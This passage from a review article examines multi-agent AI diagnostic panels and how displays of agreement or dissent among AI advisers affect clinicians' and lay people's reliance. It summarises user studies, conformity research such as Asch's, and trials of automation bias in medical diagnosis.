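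However, the screen makes these disagreements look sharper than they are, because it displays "Disagree" both when an agent rejects a claim and when it accepts the general point but suggests a qualification. Agreement can also mislead, because all the agents run on one model, GPT-5-mini. Koh and colleagues warn against treating their agreement as independent confirmation.

The team first tested the software without clinicians, on data from 74 college students. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a system's accuracy on high states and its accuracy on low states. CHORAL scored 67.3 percent, a single agent 63.9 percent, and a rule that assumed nothing would change 67.2 percent. That rule can never predict a deterioration, whereas CHORAL caught 118 of 295 deteriorations, or 40 percent, and 29 percent of its warnings were correct.

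The researchers also ran the system without the lead agent. It caught 137 deteriorations but raised about 424 false alarms, compared with about 295 when the lead agent was included. Combining and reviewing the assessments therefore removed roughly 130 false alarms, but also 19 correct warnings. That is a good tradeoff for a summary, but the missing warnings are a reason to keep the original assessments available.

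### How 22 psychiatry clinicians rated CHORAL

Fourteen psychiatry residents and eight board-certified psychiatrists each read four prepared reports, two from CHORAL and two from a single agent. The reports described four of the college students, chosen because their symptoms had worsened, improved, stayed high or followed a mixed course. The single agent worked from the same summary of the student's data but wrote all four assessments and the conclusion in one pass. Its dashboard had a similar layout but lacked the views of drafts and reviews.

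The last column of the table shows whether the difference remained statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of questions.

| Question | CHORAL | Single agent | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could find disagreements or alternative interpretations | 5.41 | 4.25 | Yes |
| Could find grounds to challenge the judgment | 5.07 | 4.45 | Yes |
| Could tell what to rely on from what to verify | 5.11 | 4.61 | Yes |
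| Evidence helped in judging the assessment | 5.20 | 4.75 | Yes |
| Could trace the judgment to its data | 5.55 | 5.20 | No |
| Could decide which concerns came first | 5.02 | 4.95 | No |
| Amount and organization of information suited practice | 4.50 | 4.70 | No |
| Could fit into existing workflow | 4.70 | 4.57 | No |

Only these four of the 13 questions showed a significant difference, and all four concern checking the system's reasoning. One clinician using the single agent could see the conclusion but had to work out alone which part of the reasoning to dispute. Another had "something concrete to challenge" with CHORAL, such as an interpretation that was too strong for the evidence. A third went back to the patient data to see which of two interpretations it supported better. One clinician said that agreement between agents mattered little, but that a reason for agreeing or disagreeing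 was useful.

CHORAL did not clearly help clinicians decide what to do next. They said they needed to know why a patient had come in, which medicines the patient took and what had happened recently in the patient's life to rank the patient's problems. The phone data contained none of this, so adding more agents to read the same data would be unlikely to help with the ranking. Some clinicians also found the suggested follow-up questions too generic to use without rewording.

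The participants thought CHORAL would be more useful before an appointment than during one, when they also have to attend to the patient, the records and the medication list. One said they probably wouldn't read the whole deliberation. Another wanted to see only "where they disagreed, what changed, and what is still unresolved." Koh and colleagues conclude that a screen should prioritize these events and compress routine agreement. Their results support making dissent visible without scrolling, but only as something participants preferred, since nobody tested a shorter version of the dashboard.

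Some of the praise is a reason for caution. One psychiatrist probably wouldn't read every exchange between the agents, but felt more comfortable "just knowing that the final answer was checked from several angles". Those angles all came from one model. A questionnaire can't distinguish this kind of comfort from justified trust, because a clinician who is wrongly reassured will also rate the system higher.

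### What the two comparisons can explain

The teams changed different things between their two versions:

| | MDTRoom test | CHORAL test |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the same | Model and agents | Model and summary of patient data |
| Changed | Display and controls | Number of agents, extra searches, review steps and display |
| What could explain the ratings | The display, the controls or both | Any of the changes, alone or together |

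MDTRoom's results are therefore better evidence about how to present a panel, but they can't show which feature made the difference, because the badges, timeline, conflict list and correction tool all appeared together.

CHORAL's results can't show that several agents are better for clinicians than one, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. CHORAL processed about five times as much text per case as the single agent and had screens for alternative interpretations that the single-agent version lacked. But the single agent had instructions to list evidence against each assessment, so a better display might have shown clinicians some alternatives without extra agents. To separate the effect of extra agents from the effect of the display, researchers would need to test both one agent and several agents with a plain display and with a detailed one.

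High ratings in either test also don't show that clinicians made better decisions. Kuai and colleagues asked participants for a working diagnosis in each case but did not publish how many were right. Even if they had, there were only 12 diagnoses per interface, so a result of nine correct against six could easily be chance. Koh and colleagues did not ask for a decision that they could score, although they had data on how each student was doing two weeks later. A larger study could ask clinicians to predict that outcome themselves with each version of the dashboard.

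### Other multi-agent tools that clinicians have tried

Microsoft's Healthcare Agent Orchestrator (HAO) helps doctors prepare cancer cases for tumour boards. According to *Demo* (2025), a lead agent calls on only the specialist agents a case needs and records their intermediate results. A clinician can ask for a quick, cited timeline of the patient's history or have several agents produce a longer report. HAO's agents mostly divide up the work and do not vote, but the record of their steps serves a similar purpose to the detailed views in MDTRoom and CHORAL.

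In *Exploring the Future of AI in Clinical Collaboration* (Li, Hall and colleagues, 2026), 16 oncologists prepared cases with HAO and with Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant. They were more willing to adopt HAO. But they were often overconfident in the AI's summaries and sceptical of the treatments it recommended. Neither links to sources nor the record of the agents' steps brought their trust into line with what the systems could do. This is the best reason not to treat the MDTRoom and CHORAL ratings as evidence of appropriate reliance, since doctors can prefer a tool and see its reasoning but still trust the wrong parts of it.

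*A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator*, carried out at the Mayo Clinic, found that use of HAO was associated with shorter reviews, and 96 percent of survey responses indicated that it would save time. HAO's summaries tended to capture what the reference summaries contained but also added other material. Reviewers liked having sources attached to statements, but some links were unreliable or did not lead to the specific primary source, which would be a serious flaw in a dissent card. The evaluation describes its results as preliminary and does not claim to establish clinical safety.

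Google's g-AMIE is a multi-agent system whose test did include graded decisions. One agent interviews the patient by text, a second checks that no reply contains individual medical advice, and a third writes a note with proposed diagnoses and a plan. A physician then reviews the case in a "clinician cockpit", which Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues designed with ten outpatient doctors (*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, 2025). The cockpit shows the interview transcript, the editable note and a draft message to the patient. The physician either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

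The researchers tested the system with patient actors in 60 simulated scenarios. In the other groups, either early-career doctors or nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the interviews and wrote the notes, under the same ban on giving advice. Independent physicians judged the final decisions better when g-AMIE had prepared the case. The supervising physicians used the same cockpit for every group, so the trial compared ways of preparing the case, not screens. The cockpit has no votes or dissent to show because its agents do different jobs. Vedadi and colleagues add that the set-up does not match existing practice and probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

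A trial of MDTRoom could grade results the same way. It would show every group the same debate among the agents, vary only the screen, and have independent physicians judge the final diagnoses without knowing which screen each clinician had used.

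## How agreement and dissent among AI advisers sway people

Researchers test whether a display leads people to accept good advice and reject bad advice by comparing people's decisions with the correct answers, ideally both before and after the advice. Most experiments with several AI advisers tested lay people on tasks such as predicting incomes or judging film reviews, so their results apply to doctors only by analogy.

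### Measuring good and bad changes of mind

In a typical experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and answers again. Three measures describe the result:

- **Switch fraction:** of the cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice, the share in which the person changed it to match.
- **RAIR (relative AI reliance):** of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person corrected the answer.
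- **RSR (relative self-reliance):** of the cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the answer.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses all three. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) attributes RAIR and RSR to Schemmer and colleagues. Ideally, both would equal 1. A low RAIR means people reject too much good advice, and a low RSR means they accept too much bad advice.

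Suppose doctors judge 200 invented cases, each of which is either pneumonia or a clot. They agree with the AI panel from the start on 120 cases, and 100 of those answers are right. They disagree on the other 80, where the panel is right on 40 and wrong on 40. The table compares a plain display with one that shows the votes.

| | Plain display | Display with votes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected | 20 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
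| RAIR | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Right first answers kept | 32 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| RSR | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Switch fraction | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Correct final answers | 152 of 200 | 152 of 200 |

With the votes on screen, the doctors corrected eight more mistakes but also gave up eight more correct answers, so accuracy stayed at 76 percent and would not show the change. If the eight correct answers they gave up were diagnoses of clots, the new display would be worse for patients.

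A person who switches in 60 percent of disagreements, no matter who is right, has a RAIR of 0.6 and an RSR of 0.4. The two add up to 1 at any such fixed rate of switching, so a higher sum means that the person can tell good advice from bad to some extent. In the example, the votes made the doctors more willing to switch, but they were no better at choosing when to, since the sum is 1.3 for both displays.

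Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, point out that these measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. They would therefore miss the "false confirmation" that Pozzi and colleagues worry about, where the doctor and the AI make the same mistake.

### One, three or five advisers

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) is the most direct test of panels. Its 348 participants were people in Asia who do small paid tasks online, not clinicians. In the main study, 260 of them received advice from one, three or five AIs. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Participants answered, read each AI's prediction and explanation in turn, and then answered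 again.

Every AI was right on exactly 70 percent of the cases. The AIs were decision trees, a simple kind of statistical model, and a language model only wrote their explanations. They did not consult each other, so their votes correspond to a medical panel's first votes.

Participants were right 64 percent of the time before they saw any advice. On the income task, their final accuracy was 73.7 percent with three AIs and 70.6 percent with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68 percent with three and 64 percent with one. The number of AIs made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. If the AIs' errors had been unrelated, a majority of three would have been right 78 percent of the time and a majority of five 84 percent. But the AIs had learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many errors.

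Larger panels did not consistently make people switch more often either. The vote split was much more strongly associated with switching. The table gives RAIR and then RSR, with the majority's answer counted as the advice.

| Votes | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 0.90 / 0.21 | 0.54 / 0.42 | 0.59 / 0.32 |
| 2–1 | 0.46 / 0.60 | 0.31 / 0.75 | 0.37 / 0.65 |
| 5–0 | 0.99 / 0.20 | 0.68 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.44 |
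| 4–1 | 0.80 / 0.51 | 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.43 / 0.62 |
| 3–2 | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.22 / 0.84 | 0.24 / 0.67 |

When three AIs agreed about someone's income, participants corrected 90 percent of their mistakes. But when all three were wrong, participants kept only 21 percent of their correct answers. With a two-to-one split, they corrected fewer mistakes (46 percent) and kept more correct answers (60 percent).

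For panels of three, RAIR and RSR add up to between 0.91 and 1.11, depending on the task and the vote, so participants could barely tell good advice from bad. They seem to have used the votes mainly to decide how readily to switch, which helps only if a unanimous panel is right more often than a divided one.

With five AIs, participants became more accurate on all three tasks after seeing a four-to-one split, but a three-to-two split made no significant difference to their accuracy on any task. Participants became less confident after a three-to-two split on the income and reoffending tasks, while a four-to-one split hardly changed their confidence. Some participants said disagreement among the AIs had confused them.

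### Why the votes may not explain the difference

Tsuchiya and Baba randomized the number of AIs but not how they voted. The AIs tended to agree on easier cases, so comparing unanimous votes with split ones also means comparing easier cases with harder ones. On the income task with three AIs, participants' confidence before seeing any advice averaged 3.90 out of 6 on cases where the AIs agreed and 3.47 on cases where they split.

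This could especially distort the RSR. If every AI is wrong about someone's income, the profile is probably misleading, as with a highly educated manager who earns little. A participant who got such a case right may have been guessing and so gave up the answer easily. Unanimous mistakes were also rare. In the reoffending task with five AIs, RSR scores varied about as much as they would if every participant scored either 0 or 1, so many probably rest on only one or two cases.

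A better test would show everyone the same cases and decide at random whether the panel appears unanimous or split. Lee and Lee (2026) came closer in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*. They had 127 British and American adults discuss a factual claim and a policy question with three AI agents in a group chat. They randomly assigned participants to three agents that all disagreed with them, to one that disagreed and two that supported them, or to a group in which one agent disagreed at first and all three did by the end.

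In Lee and Lee's study, participants changed their opinions on factual claims fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them. This supports the idea that agreement itself is persuasive, but these participants also read three opposing arguments instead of one, which may explain some of the effect. The researchers measured changes in participants' opinions and confidence, not whether they ended up with the right answer.

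The group that gradually turned against the participant most closely resembles a medical panel in consultation. By the end, participants who faced this group had gained more confidence than those who faced a single opponent throughout. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like growing evidence even when the underlying information hasn't changed. A doctor who watches agent 5 switch from embolism to pneumonia could get the same impression. Other participants became suspicious when agents switched without explanation.

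### What a single dissenter does

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) asked groups of seven to nine male students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one student in each group were secretly working for him, and on 12 of 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People doing this task alone make mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. Under pressure from the group, the 123 real participants chose the wrong line 36.8 percent of the time, although about a quarter never gave in.

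Participants made errors 3.6 percent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 percent against two and 31.8 percent against three, but fifteen opponents had no more effect than three. If the same is true of AI panels, 31 agreeing models might sway a doctor little more than three would.

A single ally who gave the correct answer cut errors to a quarter of their usual level. To test whether the ally had to be right, Asch then had one person disagree with the majority by choosing an even worse line, and participants' errors still fell to 9 percent. A Macmillan textbook describes a later experiment in which a dissenter with thick glasses, who complained of not seeing the lines well, also reduced conformity.

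On a medical panel, a dissenting agent might help a doctor hold on to a correct diagnosis even if the agent's own answer is wrong. But a worthless dissent might also make a doctor more willing to reject good advice.

In another version of Asch's experiment, the ally gave correct answers for six rounds and then joined the majority. Participants' errors rose to about the level seen with a unanimous majority. When the ally instead left the room for an appointment, errors rose less. A doctor who suspected a clot could be swayed in a similar way if the one agent that shared the suspicion changed sides, making the final vote five to nil. This is another reason to mark the switch and say whether new test results prompted it.

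Asch's main result has held up fairly well. In a Swiss experiment with 210 people, Franzen and Mader (2023, *The power of social influence*) found an error rate of 33 percent, which fell to 25 percent among those paid for correct answers. They also cite an analysis of 44 close replications in which the error rate averaged 25 percent.

### Whether machines exert the same pressure

People may follow a group because they think it is probably right or because they don't want to stand out. Asch's participants had to answer aloud in front of the others, but a doctor alone at a screen has no reason to feel embarrassed in front of software. People's tendency to treat agreement as evidence should therefore carry over to AI panels better than their reluctance to stand out.

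Studies of whether people conform to machines have had mixed results. One study that repeated Asch's experiment with robots found no significant conformity, but another did, according to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025). Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, found that groups of AI agents shifted people's opinions further than fewer agents did and made people feel more pressure to conform, especially when the agents disagreed with them. Younger participants were more easily influenced. However, the discussions were about social issues, which have no correct answer.

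On prediction tasks, which have correct answers, people seem to treat agreement mainly as evidence. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants rated the pressure they felt from the AIs at only 1.1 to 1.6 out of 6 on average. One participant in the main study said the majority "seemed more correct" after several AIs had given the same view. In a second study, 88 new participants saw AIs with human faces, names and a conversational tone. These participants were no more accurate and no more likely to switch answers than people who saw the standard version.

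Following a majority for this reason can be sensible, since several fairly reliable advisers are often better than one. It is a mistake when people overestimate how much independent evidence the agreement represents. Research cited in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that people respond more to whether a language model's answers are consistent than to whether they are correct, so they may easily make this mistake. Removing the agents' faces and job titles would not prevent it.

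### Second opinions reduce trust in good advice too

Lu, Wang and Yin tested the smallest possible panel, an AI plus one second opinion. They had 428 online workers decide whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of them. Some participants also saw another worker's opinion on every review. These participants followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Their accuracy did not change significantly, and those whose second adviser often disagreed with the AI took longer to decide.

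Improvement is difficult because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Rejecting an extra 1 percent of its good advice therefore cancels out the benefit of rejecting an extra 3 percent of its bad advice. With a panel that is right 90 percent of the time, it would cancel out the benefit of rejecting an extra 9 percent.

In a second experiment with 516 people, labeling the second opinion as from "another worker" or "another AI model" made little difference. In two of the four groups, accuracy was significantly lower than without a second opinion. These results suggest that a dissenting AI can raise doubts much as a dissenting person does.

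A third experiment, with 336 people, let participants request the second opinion. Overall, those given this option again followed both bad and good advice less often. Those who asked at least once did better than comparable people without the option, because they followed less of the bad advice without rejecting more of the good. This held only when the second adviser usually agreed with the AI, and people who ask may also be more careful in ways the comparison missed. The result gives some support to showing routine disagreements on request, although doctors who never ask would not benefit.

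A second opinion can come with an argument. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, asked 178 lay people to spot fake hotel reviews. One group saw an AI model's prediction with the words supporting it highlighted. Another group also saw a second model's opposing prediction and the words supporting it. The second group followed the first model's wrong predictions less often, and the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

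Another group saw a single model's evidence both for and against the prediction. They followed wrong predictions more often than people who saw a second model's dissent. A merged list of pros and cons may therefore prevent over-reliance less effectively than a separate dissenting view, which is a reason to show dissent separately from the panel's summary.

The experiment, however, was unusually favourable to dissent. Reingold and colleagues used only reviews on which the two models disagreed, and the first model was wrong on eight of the 20, so the dissenting model was right 40 percent of the time. The minority in the *Minority Sentinel* experiments was right 25.5 percent of the time. The same scepticism towards the first model would do more harm when dissent is less often right.

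### How doctors may react differently

Expertise doesn't fully protect doctors from bad advice. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, endoscopists followed an AI's opinion more when it was right than when it was wrong, but wrong advice still swayed them. *Do as AI say* found that physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a person. Those with less expertise in the task were especially likely to agree with advice.

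Less experienced doctors may also have the most to gain. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found that doctors without special expertise in reading X-rays benefited considerably from correct, annotated advice. All the advice was correct, so the study could not show how often these doctors would have followed incorrect advice. A unanimous panel might lead junior doctors to correct more of their errors but also to abandon more correct answers.

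Doctors may also be **reluctant to take advice**. Participants in the trauma experiment had a RAIR of only 0.23 and an RSR of 0.94. They relied on themselves far more than the online workers did, although they received advice late and from a single source. For such doctors, the main problem could be getting them to consider good advice at all, and disagreement within a panel may give them another reason to ignore it.

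**Responsibility** could have the same effect. In *German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5 percent of respondents agreed that the physician's judgment should prevail when it conflicts with a well-tested, accurate algorithm. Tsuchiya and Baba reminded participants in the reoffending task that such predictions have serious consequences, and these participants followed the AI less than those who predicted incomes, though the tasks also differed in other ways. One participant in the reoffending task said that they could not let the AI take responsibility.

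High stakes can make people either more or less likely to follow a group. Franzen and Mader describe a small study in which a reward for correct answers reduced conformity on an easy task but increased it on a hard one. People who care about being right may rely on the group when they can't work out the answer themselves. A doctor may also worry about having to justify overruling five AI agents. Online experiments can't reproduce that pressure because it comes from colleagues and the law, not the software.

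Time pressure makes a vote count more tempting, because counting votes is quicker than reading arguments, and it leaves less time to work through disagreement. Tsuchiya and Baba required participants to read every AI's explanation and answer a question about it, but a hurried doctor would probably skip most of the explanations and see only the split. Experienced clinicians interviewed for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* described consulting AI mainly when they were still unsure after their own assessment, which would limit the extra reading to difficult cases.

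### What this means for unanimous panels

A unanimous panel's diagnosis should appear on one line, not in five separate boxes. Designers could also show, alongside the error rate and the note about shared models, a cue proposed by Lee and Lee that indicates when agents rely on the same sources or recycle the same evidence. The doctor should also be able to see which findings each agent used, since the models that Bolla and colleagues tested often agreed on an answer while citing different clinical concepts.

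Lee and Lee suggest slowing people down when agents converge quickly, for example by asking for a justification or waiting before showing that the agents agree. Doctors would probably click through such steps out of habit if they appeared for every patient, so a prompt to check for a specific illness that no agent mentioned seems a better use of their time.

Developers also shouldn't add artificial dissent just to make doctors more sceptical. Suppose doctors disagree with a panel in 100 cases, the panel is right in 70 of them, and the doctors react like the participants in the income task with three AIs. If the panel looked unanimous every time, the doctors would be right in about 69 cases (0.90 × 70 + 0.21 × 30). If it looked split two to one every time, they would be right in only about 50 (0.46 × 70 + 0.60 × 30).

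In this example, showing dissent stops people from abandoning about 12 correct answers, but also from correcting about 31 wrong ones. Showing it is worthwhile only if abandoning a correct answer does at least 2.6 times as much harm as failing to correct a wrong one. The numbers are only illustrative, because the unanimous and split votes came from different cases. Still, they support showing dissent on the first screen only when it concerns a dangerous, treatable illness.

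### What this means for near-even splits

A three-to-two vote gives a doctor little reason to prefer the majority, and Tsuchiya and Baba's participants gained nothing from such a vote on average. This supports the layout sketched earlier for a near-even split, which gives both diagnoses equal space so that the doctor can compare two arguments instead of five opinions.

Tsuchiya and Baba suggest making the AIs' reasons easier to compare, or having the AIs debate before showing a consensus or a summary of pros and cons. They warn that filtering out too much disagreement could increase over-reliance. Making the reasons easier to compare seems safer for medicine, since correct dissents are often lost when agents consult each other.

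The loss of confidence after a near-even split may be appropriate, because a doctor should be less sure if the panel can't distinguish pneumonia from a clot. The participants had to choose one of two answers, so they couldn't act on their doubt as a doctor could by examining the patient again or ordering a scan. An experiment that offered those options might find a benefit that forced-choice accuracy doesn't measure.

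## Trials of whether clinicians decide differently

Other researchers have measured clinicians' decisions, not just ratings like those for MDTRoom and CHORAL. None of the main trials so far showed clinicians a panel's votes, but several tested something close to one part of a panel's display, such as a warning light based on three models or a table of points where the clinician and the AI disagreed.

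### When doctors follow wrong advice

In 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

Errors planted in the AI advice lowered physicians' diagnostic scores by 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95 percent interval, 8.3 to 19.7), according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Physicians offered the flawed advice got their first-choice diagnosis right in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent in the group offered error-free advice. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70 percent of participants did so, NEJM Clinician reported.

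The 14 points are an average over all six cases, three of which came with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the planted errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three. However, every participant had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than no advice.

Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence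 Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-imaging decisions, also found more advanced residents much less prone to automation bias, but only 20 residents took part.

Doctors may not learn from results which advice to distrust. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as either highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, since 70 percent of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The physicians saw each outcome immediately, yet they gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. Afterwards they rated it as more effective in the first group (69.5 against 51 on a 100-point scale, where 50 was correct for both). In a second experiment, the physicians did not notice that the drug had no effect.

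Part of the problem was that they tested the "barely sensitive" patients less, and so saw fewer of them recover. A doctor who rarely acts on a panel's minority diagnoses would also struggle to learn how often those diagnoses are right, which is another reason for the screen to show counts from past cases.

### When doctors ignore good advice

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists in Germany to classify 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, then showed them an AI's answer and let them reconsider. The dermatologists accepted the AI's correction in only 10 percent of the cases where they were wrong and it was right (139 of 1,384), and kept their own answer in 86 percent of the cases where they were right and it was wrong (487 of 569).

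The dermatologists' accuracy rose by only about 1 percentage point. In about 5,350 decisions, they corrected 139 mistakes but changed 82 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 57. If they had followed the AI in every disagreement, their accuracy would have risen by about 15 percentage points, because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

The dermatologists were also no better at choosing when to switch than the lay people who took advice from several AIs. They switched in 10 percent of the cases where switching would have helped and in 14 percent of those where it would have done harm. Küper and colleagues report stronger reliance on correct advice in a separate test, but the effect was very small. A display that only makes such doctors more willing to take the AI's advice would improve their accuracy as long as the AI is usually right.

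The studies differ in ways that could explain the contrast. The dermatologists had an average of 15 years' experience and had already committed to an answer. The physicians in Pakistan could read ChatGPT's reasoning before deciding, and their cases came from several fields of medicine. A hospital therefore can't assume that its doctors trust AI too much or too little.

Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that an algorithm that outperforms doctors can help only by sometimes disagreeing with them, but doctors don't know what to do with advice that conflicts with their own view. They suggest structured ways of working through such conflicts. A dissent card could serve this purpose.

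### A warning light based on three models

The closest test of a multi-model signal appeared in June 2026. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate and clinically significant errors. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw two cues:

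- ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, as a reminder that it makes mistakes;
- a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case, both derived from the average of three models from different companies.

Reviewers graded the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95 percent interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The benefit is probably real, but it could be very small.

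The trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva sets out the planned rules for the light. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light would turn red if their average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, and orange if it was at or above that accuracy but below 100 percent. It would turn green only if all three models reported full confidence, and even then a standard safety warning would stay on the screen.

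The entry does not give the colours for the six cases, and the result is hard to interpret without them. If all three flawed recommendations got a red light and none of the sound ones did, the physicians had a perfect error detector, which no hospital could count on. If some flawed recommendations got an orange light, the light gave little warning in those cases, and the gain may have come from physicians being more cautious in general.

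The effects of the two cues also can't be separated, because the same group saw both. The benchmark figure alone might have made the physicians check everything more carefully. To find out, the researchers would have needed four groups: one that saw neither cue, two that each saw a different cue, and one that saw both. The graded score adds to the uncertainty because it covers possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps, as well as the final diagnosis. A physician could have earned a higher score by listing more opposing evidence without changing the diagnosis.

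The gain of 7.6 points and the loss of 14.0 in the earlier trial don't show that the cues undo about half the harm, because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different participants, and the later one had no group with error-free advice.

The light would probably work less well in practice than in the trial. The researchers planted the errors, so the rating models were not especially likely to make the same ones. But they might well make the same mistake as ChatGPT when the mistake is its own, and so rate the wrong answer highly. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, also wrote the recommendations.

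Averaging also hides dissent. If ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 90 percent, ratings of 100, 100 and 76 produce the same orange light as three ratings of 92, because both sets average 92. The light doesn't show that one rating in the first set was much lower than the others. The trial is therefore evidence for an uncertainty signal drawn from several models, but not for showing votes or a dissenting argument.

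In *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each and found only two that tested a display of the AI's certainty. In one, 91 participants read heart tracings with an index of the software's certainty. The index improved their diagnoses overall, but they did worse when it showed high certainty, possibly because of automation bias. In the other, 220 physicians read chest X-rays. When the AI was uncertain, explanations helped the experts but not the others.

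The result with heart tracings suggests that a reassuring signal, such as a unanimous vote, needs as much care as a warning.

### Comparing the clinician's view with the AI's

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues directly tested a display of disagreement, though between a clinician and one AI system. The 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. After the clinician and the AI had each assessed a case, the AI could produce a table showing whether the clinician, the AI or both had suggested each possible diagnosis, with a short critique of the evidence for and against it.

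In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, clinicians wrote down their own answers before they consulted it. Two physicians then graded the answers without knowing which group they came from:

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did significantly better than clinicians without AI. The three-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, and so could the AI's lead over clinicians who used it.

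An earlier trial that gave physicians ordinary GPT-4 for the same cases found no significant benefit, and Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to their collaborative design. The comparison suggests this but doesn't prove it, partly because 32 percent of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, against 8 percent in this one. No group used the new system without the comparison table, so the table's separate effect is unknown. The 75 percent baseline came from the first answers of the clinicians who later consulted the AI, and some of them might have improved just by taking a second look.

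Consulting the AI sometimes made answers worse. Everett and colleagues gave the final diagnosis and next steps a separate combined score, since these would affect a patient most. When clinicians answered before seeing the AI's opinion, this score rose afterward in 52 cases and fell in 12, or 8 percent. The increases totaled 102 marks and the decreases 13, but the marks don't measure how much harm each error would do.

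The clinicians' answers swayed the AI, too. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, although its instructions were to disregard them while forming its own view. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 48 percent of cases when it had seen them, but in only 3 percent when it had answered first. Its recommended next steps showed the same pattern (52 against 24 percent). A clinician who reads "both suggested pneumonia" in the comparison table would take that as a second opinion, when the AI may partly be repeating the clinician's own answer.

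A panel can avoid this problem fairly easily if its software stores the clinician's answer and doesn't send it to any agent until all the first votes are in. Telling the agents to ignore the answer isn't enough, since that instruction failed here. Ordinary software should also produce the comparison where possible, because the AI left the table out in 10 percent of the cases in which clinicians answered first.

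### Reasons or a list of alternatives

Most proposals for showing minority opinions use some kind of list. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues' *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about lists. In the experiment, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five ranked diagnoses with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

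| | AI's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the AI's explanation was sound. Step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than either alternative. Spitzer and colleagues think it helped the radiologists notice where the AI had gone wrong. They suggest that the list had the opposite effect because five options look complete, so a reader stops considering anything else.

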